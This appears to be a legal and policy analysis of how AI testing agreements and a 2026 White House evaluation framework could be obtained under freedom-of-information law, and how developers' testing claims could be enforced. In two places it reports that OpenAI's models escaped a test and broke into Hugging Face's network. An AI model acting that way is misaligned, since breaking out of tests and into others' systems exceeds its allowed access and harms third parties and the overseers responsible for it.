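When NIST announced the first two memoranda, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was not sharing them because of "commercial sensitivities". Because this was a remark to a news outlet, NIST did not have to cite a legal exemption or identify the sensitive passages. If someone requested the memoranda under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), NIST would have to justify a refusal, and the requester could then sue. No court appears to have ruled on a request for either memorandum.

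Some of the contents could well be sensitive, such as a schedule of future models or a description of how the company guards its weights. But a competitor would learn nothing about the technology from a 30-day notice period or a sentence stating that the memorandum is not legally binding. Under FOIA, an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. NASA has published agreements with SpaceX after blacking out confidential passages, and NIST could do the same.

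### The American exemptions

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions matter here. Since 2016, an agency can withhold records under most exemptions only if it also reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. It fits NIST's explanation best, and the Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

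A developer could probably show that it keeps the terms of its testing agreement private, and NIST may have promised to do the same. It is less clear that the terms were "obtained from" the developer, because the two sides wrote them together. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court held that details of emergency loans to banks were not "obtained from" the banks, because the central bank had generated that information by deciding to lend. In 2002, however, a trial court in Washington protected from disclosure the royalty rates that companies had negotiated with the National Institutes of Health. A developer's account of its own security clearly comes from the developer, but a promise by NIST to return results within three weeks looks more like NIST's own information.

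Judges also disagree about the harm an agency must foresee. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a 2019 case about border-wall contracts, one judge expected the agency to explain how disclosure would hurt the companies' business or a similar interest. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, decided the same year, another judge thought the loss of confidentiality was enough harm by itself. Under the first approach, NIST would have trouble withholding a routine termination clause.

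**Exemption 5** covers communications within and between agencies that the government could keep out of a lawsuit, such as legal advice and internal debate. It probably does not cover a signed agreement, because the developer is not an agency. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), Native American tribes had written to the department about how to allocate scarce water. The Supreme Court held that the letters were not internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests against other users. A developer negotiating over access to its model also represents its own interests. NIST could withhold its lawyers' comments on a draft, but probably not the signed agreement.

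**Exemption 1** covers properly classified records. The 2024 memoranda were probably unclassified, since classification would have given the spokesperson a simpler reason for keeping them private. The 2026 agreements support classified testing and might have classified annexes, though an agreement about classified work can itself be unclassified.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or specifically allows an agency to withhold. If a testing agreement is a CRADA, the CRADA statute would protect the developer's secrets, but it might not protect the rest of the document.

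Exemption 4 is therefore NIST's best argument, and it would probably justify redacting the memoranda rather than withholding them completely.

### The British exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to DSIT and therefore to the UK institute. Anyone can ask for a document without giving a reason, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

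Section 41 exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. A signed contract often falls outside this exemption. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a journalist wanted the terms the council had given the airline Ryanair at the council's airport. The tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the agreed terms from Ryanair, because a contract is the product of both parties. Technical details a developer supplied for a schedule to the contract could still be exempt.

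Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. The department must then weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. Ryanair's terms fell within this exemption, but the tribunal still favoured disclosure. DSIT could argue that a testing contract deserves more protection because publication might discourage developers from lending models. This is a serious argument for withholding the access arrangements but a weak one for withholding a clause on which country's law applies.

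Section 24 allows the department to withhold information when national security requires it, again subject to a public interest test. Section 23 covers information that came from, or relates to, security bodies such as GCHQ, and has no such test. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so DSIT could probably withhold any passage about the centre's role in a test. In some cases a department can also refuse to say whether it holds a document.

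DSIT does release some records about AI. In March 2025 it gave *New Scientist* the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT in his official role. Those records did not contain a developer's secrets, so their release is weak evidence of how the department would treat a request for a testing contract. No such request appears to have led to a published decision.

### The request for the 2026 framework

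On 3 August 2026, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this did not mean officials were going to "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

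Protect Democracy is a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States. On 7 August it sent nearly identical requests to four bodies: the Treasury; the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had handled the export directive to Anthropic; and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought:

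- the complete text of the framework
- records identifying the companies that had joined, or that officials had invited or considered
- records identifying the framework's legal authority
- the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities under the same executive order

The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold for a covered frontier model. It also did not send a request to NIST or ask for the institute's testing agreements, so even a complete victory might not reveal the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

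Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege".

Protect Democracy asked the four bodies to hurry, and none agreed to. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) gives the group's account of their replies. ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". OSTP replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so El-Mallawany, the group's lawyer, pasted the text into an email. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged the requests by the end of the month.

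The group sued on 1 September in the federal trial court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, number 1:26-cv-03064). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. It argued that winning later would not be enough, because each new model could pass through the review before anybody outside had seen the rules.

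The first documents arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages from OSTP that were almost entirely redacted. The pages showed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request and no longer asked for a list of participating developers. The narrowed request covered the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, records given to AI companies that set out GOLD EAGLE's terms, and documents identifying the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early.

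In a letter dated 30 October, ONCD refused on behalf of all four defendants to release anything further. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November and noted that it came despite the September agreement. An agency that agrees to process records can normally still claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily break the agreement.

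### The government's grounds

With its letter, ONCD sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
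| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the remark. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The order's three levels of classification refer to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage", so it is unclear which level ONCD meant.

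Officials had also discussed the framework with several companies. If they showed classified text to employees without security clearances, the classification claim would look weaker, though the companies may have sent people with clearances. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, so classification is probably still the hardest ground for Protect Democracy to defeat.

The Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. Government rules for reviewing models do not look like that kind of information, unless they reproduce something a company supplied.

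For Exemption 5, the government cites internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications. OSTP (2021), one of the four defendants, explained when it refused an earlier FOIA request that the deliberation test requires information to be internal to the executive branch, come before a decision, and contain recommendations or similar advice. A finished framework that officials have shown to companies would seem to fail all three requirements.

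The government could reply that the framework was not finished. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies met officials on 4 August to review the "current draft", although the White House had announced a day earlier that the framework was complete. If the 31 July version was a draft, the government has a stronger claim for that version but would then have to account for the final one.

The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. The judge objected to what was in effect "secret law". The framework has been shared outside the government, with private companies, which helps Protect Democracy's case if the document is unclassified.

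The government has a much better case for withholding the draft executive order, because a draft that lawyers discussed before the president signed the final version is a standard example of internal deliberation. But it cited this draft as the record covering the legal authority for both programmes. If the search was complete, the four defendants may have no separate document explaining the legal basis for the framework.

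Exemption 4 fits the emails about trusted partners well. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that the developers submitted, and companies normally keep such lists private. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the emails identify partners "cleared" for early access, which suggests that officials were approving the lists, not just receiving them. The index includes no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, so either those terms are not in writing or the search did not find them.

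No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims. The judge could ask for fuller explanations or read the documents in private before deciding.

### Who is left guessing

A developer that was not at the August meeting must decide whether to volunteer for a process it has not seen. Semafor reported industry concern that such firms might stay out because they knew too little about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An established company can plan a launch around the review, but a start-up may not learn about a requirement until an official calls.

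Business customers cannot tell why a competitor received a model before they did. A bank that missed an early release might have failed a security check, or perhaps nobody proposed it as a partner. Without published criteria, it cannot fix a problem or show that officials treated it unfairly. Protect Democracy argued that secrecy could also hide favouritism, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. The group presented no evidence that a donation had affected a decision about a model.

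Legislators have to write laws without being able to read the terms of the federal process. The group's lawyers filed a declaration by Josh Becker, a California state senator, and told the court that the state's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. A state could easily require a test that duplicates or conflicts with the federal review. Members of Congress did not know GOLD EAGLE's terms when they were deciding whether to renew the cybersecurity law that the programme relies on. In the U.S. Senate letter of August 2026, five senators asked to receive within 30 days an unclassified account of the administration's policy on limiting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary.

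Investors also need to know whether the government can delay a product. According to the complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A review that held up a flagship model for a month could affect a company's revenue and therefore its share price. Investors can read about the order's 30-day period, but not about what happens when officials want more time.

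Independent testers cannot tell whether the government checks for the dangers they are studying. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network in July, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Neither they nor other researchers could find out whether the framework tests for such an escape.

### The case for secrecy

The administration's defenders have justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing, according to the Daily Signal. The national security argument is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks and threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, accepted that there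 might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

The second reason is weaker because governments regularly publish rules and then amend them, and companies outside the process would find even a provisional version useful. Publishing the terms would make changes more awkward, since officials would have to explain them, and could reveal that officials had treated two developers differently.

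Developers have their own reasons to keep the terms confidential. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's confidentiality protections critical for companies that want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. A published testing agreement might also reveal when a company expects to finish its next model, or that it accepted terms a competitor had refused. The competitor's customers, or the next government seeking access, could then use those terms in their own negotiations.

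More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they supported the aim of making AI safe but objected to a confidential process. El-Mallawany cited a similar argument from Jake Taylor, whom she described as the founding director of the US institute in its CAISI period. In her summary, Taylor thinks the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards outweigh any risk from disclosing them.

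Developers kept lending models to the UK institute after DSIT published their memoranda, which offers some support for openness. But those memoranda leave out the access and security arrangements that developers most want to protect. A government can therefore publish the general terms of its cooperation with a developer and keep the sensitive details in a separate document. The White House could do the same with its seven-page framework.

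## Can outsiders enforce the promises?

If governments published the testing terms, outsiders could spot a broken promise, but they could rarely sue over it. Suppose a developer promises to let the US institute test its new model but releases the model without the test, and a hacker then uses it to steal from a bank. The test might have prevented the loss. But even if the testing agreement is a contract, the bank did not sign it, and contracts normally give rights only to the parties who made them.

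### Suing on somebody else's contract

American law makes an exception for intended beneficiaries, meaning outsiders to whom the parties meant to give an enforceable right. Life insurance is the usual example, since the buyer wants the insurer to pay someone else. A person who only happens to gain from a contract is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

Almost every government contract is meant to help the public somehow, so courts are stricter about letting outsiders enforce one. In *German Alliance Insurance v. Home Water Supply* (1912), a water company had agreed with the city of Spartanburg, South Carolina, to supply its fire hydrants. An insurer that had paid for fire damage sued the company, claiming it had failed to supply them. The Supreme Court ruled against the insurer and called suing on someone else's contract an "exceptional privilege".

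Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a company that promises the government to serve the public does not owe members of the public damages for the consequences of a breach, with two exceptions. The company can be liable if the contract provides for it. It can also be liable if the government would itself be liable for the harm, and letting the injured person sue the company directly fits the contract and the policy behind it. The bank would probably fit neither exception.

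A group may be unable to enforce a government contract even if the contract was clearly meant to help it. Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped prices for clinics treating poor patients. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of those clinics, sued, alleging overcharges. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the agreements only repeated duties from a statute, and that Congress had left enforcement of that statute to the government. The comparison is imperfect because no statute requires the AI tests, but the clinics had a much stronger claim to be intended beneficiaries than the bank does.

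In England, outsiders generally could not sue on a contract until the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on them and the parties did not intend to rule out a claim. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. In *Nisshin Shipping v Cleaves* (2003), shipbrokers used the Act to claim commission that shipowners had promised in their contracts with charterers.

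In *Dolphin Maritime v Sveriges Angfartygs* (2009), a judge held that the benefit has to be one of the purposes of the term, not just a result of performing it. A promise to give the UK institute access to a model benefits the institute directly and everyone else only indirectly. The parties can also exclude the Act, as many commercial contracts do. The Act applies only to contracts, so nobody can use it to enforce the British memoranda.

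### What a company says in public

A developer that owes the public nothing under its testing agreement can still break the law by misleading people about the tests. Four American rules matter most:

| Rule | What makes a statement unlawful | Does it matter what the company knew? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | It is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | No | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
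| Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 10b-5 | It misleads investors about something important, in connection with buying or selling shares | Yes; the company must have lied or been reckless | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), criminal prosecutors, and investors who relied on it and lost money as a result |
| Securities Act, section 11 | It is an important false or misleading statement in the registration document for a share sale | Not for the company selling the shares | Investors who bought those shares |
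| SB 53, California's frontier AI law | It is materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Partly; a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt | California's attorney general |

None of these appears to have led to a case over a claim that a government institute tested a frontier model, though there are some close comparisons.

### Consumers and the FTC

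The FTC has often enforced promises that companies made voluntarily. American companies did not have to join Privacy Shield, a scheme for handling Europeans' personal data, but the agency brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to be members. In 2014 it also took action against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, for claiming to recheck its customers every year when it had skipped more than 1,000 of those checks. An AI developer that claimed the government regularly tested its models, but had stopped submitting them, would be in a similar position.

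The agency has applied the same law to claims about how well AI works. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53%.

In February 2024 BBC News reported that Evolv, an American maker of AI weapons scanners, had retreated from a claim that a British government security agency had tested its technology. The agency did not do that kind of testing. A private company had tested the scanner using the agency's standards. The FTC sued Evolv later that year over how well its scanners detected weapons, not over the claim about government testing.

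A first FTC case usually ends with an order to stop, and the agency can seek fines if the company breaks the order. It is harder to predict whether the current FTC would bring a case against a frontier developer. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI Action Plan. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025, is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, so the agency's concerns may still come up there.

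Customers cannot sue under section 5, but many states' consumer laws let them. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled. Voters later restricted these claims to people who have lost money or property, so a customer would now have to show, for example, that they paid for a model because of a false testing claim.

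Competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), Quaker State had advertised that "tests prove" its motor oil protected engines better. Castrol won an injunction by showing that the tests did not prove this. A rival AI developer could use the same approach, though it might not want anyone examining its own testing claims.

British law bans traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved or endorsed a product. Falsely claiming that a product has been tested might also be illegal, if consumers would take the claim to mean approval or if it would otherwise mislead them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

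### Investors

Securities law applies to private companies as well as those on a stock exchange. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, put the logo of the drug company Pfizer on a report that Theranos had written about its own technology. Investors took the logo to mean that Pfizer had validated the technology. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and the report was part of the evidence. An AI developer that raised money by inventing a favourable government test result would face a similar legal risk.

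General statements of good intentions are much safer for a company. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke an ethics code the company had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, because the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it.

A prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, deserves the most careful drafting. Buyers suing under section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Federal law protects many predictions and plans that come with proper warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. Courts can still consider the warnings in those offerings.

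Anthropic's 2026 prospectus attracted attention for its warnings about the technology. Duball cites a Reuters report that the company might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither account covers what Anthropic tells investors about government testing. If the prospectus describes such tests and the description is false in some important way, buyers could sue under section 11.

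### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not define "third-party evaluator", but a government institute would probably count as one.

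"Catastrophic" here covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and in particular ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The law could therefore prohibit a false claim about a test for weapons knowledge, but probably not one about a test for political bias.

The law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. California requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer writes in that framework that "we will give the US institute access to every new frontier model before release" and then skips a test, the state could seek a penalty even if the testing agreement is not a contract. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

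The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, whose prospectus reportedly describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company might worry more about the publicity. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report violations, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. These employees are often the only people outside management who would know that a published claim was false.

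In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required, which OpenAI disputed. The accusation was not about government testing, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over a testing claim.

The public cannot enforce SB 53 directly, but people harmed by a model may have claims under other laws. After OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lawyers filed a class action under California's computer-hacking statute. According to Duball, they also cited SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI could not use the models' autonomy as a defense. The bank in the opening example might similarly argue that the developer had been careless, using the skipped test as evidence without having to enforce the testing agreement.

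### Two sentences about testing

Suppose a developer writes on its website in January, "we intend to share models with the institute," and then releases its flagship model in June without sharing it.

The sentence is about what the company intended in January. If managers planned to share models then and changed their minds in May, the January statement was true. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need evidence, such as an email from that month, that the company had no such plan. The company could also point out that it never specified which models it would share or when. It would be in a worse position if it left the sentence on its website after May, because the sentence would then describe an intention the company no longer had.

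Investors might also be able to rely on *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer might mislead investors in a similar way if it says it intends to share models with the institute but leaves out that the institute has already declined the offer.

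Now suppose the developer writes in June, "the institute tested this model before release." This is a claim about a past event, and access records and the institute's staff can show whether it happened. If the institute never received the model, the statement is false. The FTC would not have to prove that the developer lied. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show at least recklessness, but a company would struggle to explain how it could innocently believe it had given the institute access to its flagship model. California could also act if the claimed test concerned catastrophic risk.

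A half-true version is harder to judge. The institute might have had access to the model for only an afternoon and tested only its hacking ability. The sentence would be literally true, but the FTC considers the overall impression, and customers might assume that the institute had examined the model thoroughly and found it safe. The developer would answer that it wrote "tested", not "approved". It could avoid most of this argument by stating how long the test lasted and what it covered.

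Anthropic's statement that the UK institute had helped test Fable 5 was a claim of the second kind, and a British minister later confirmed it in Parliament. Outsiders usually get no such confirmation, but a regulator can demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue.

### The Seoul commitments

Public pledges are often hard for outsiders to enforce because companies tend to write them in loose language. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable. They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in the assessments, "if at all".

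A company could use no outside tester, publish a sentence admitting it, and still arguably comply with the commitments. An American developer's home government is the US government, so the developer has not clearly promised the UK institute anything under the commitments.

The signers' promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, was more definite. METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted 12 companies with published frameworks that spring. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline, and no signer seems to have faced legal action for doing so.

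Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the commitments, saying that leading AI companies from so many parts of the world had never before agreed to the same safety promises. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

### The September accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is firmer about outside scrutiny. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check those controls, and have a board committee oversee the work. It must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work.

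The auditor checks a company's controls, not what a model can do without its safeguards, so the company could pass the audit without giving any institute access to a model.

The signers did not agree to any penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". He justified relying on the companies by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but they were committed to them regardless.

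David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, who signed it, each called it a start.

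Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord more narrowly for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and could gain business from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions.

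The administration has since sounded stricter. In October its task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The export directive to Anthropic in June had already shown that the government can punish a company without a penalty clause. But customers and members of the public cannot make officials use that power.

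The accord could still matter in a consumer case. The companies wrote that the controls and audits would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology. That statement would help the FTC argue that claims about the audits affect people's choices. It probably would not make customers intended beneficiaries, because the accord does not look like a contract.

The dates the companies agreed to in December make their promises easier to check, though Stan reports that audits have no completion deadline and that the companies only "aim" to hold their board reviews by the end of January. If a company announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it has not, a regulator could pursue it for making a false statement of fact. If it admits that it is still looking, it has missed the end-of-year deadline but probably has not broken any law.
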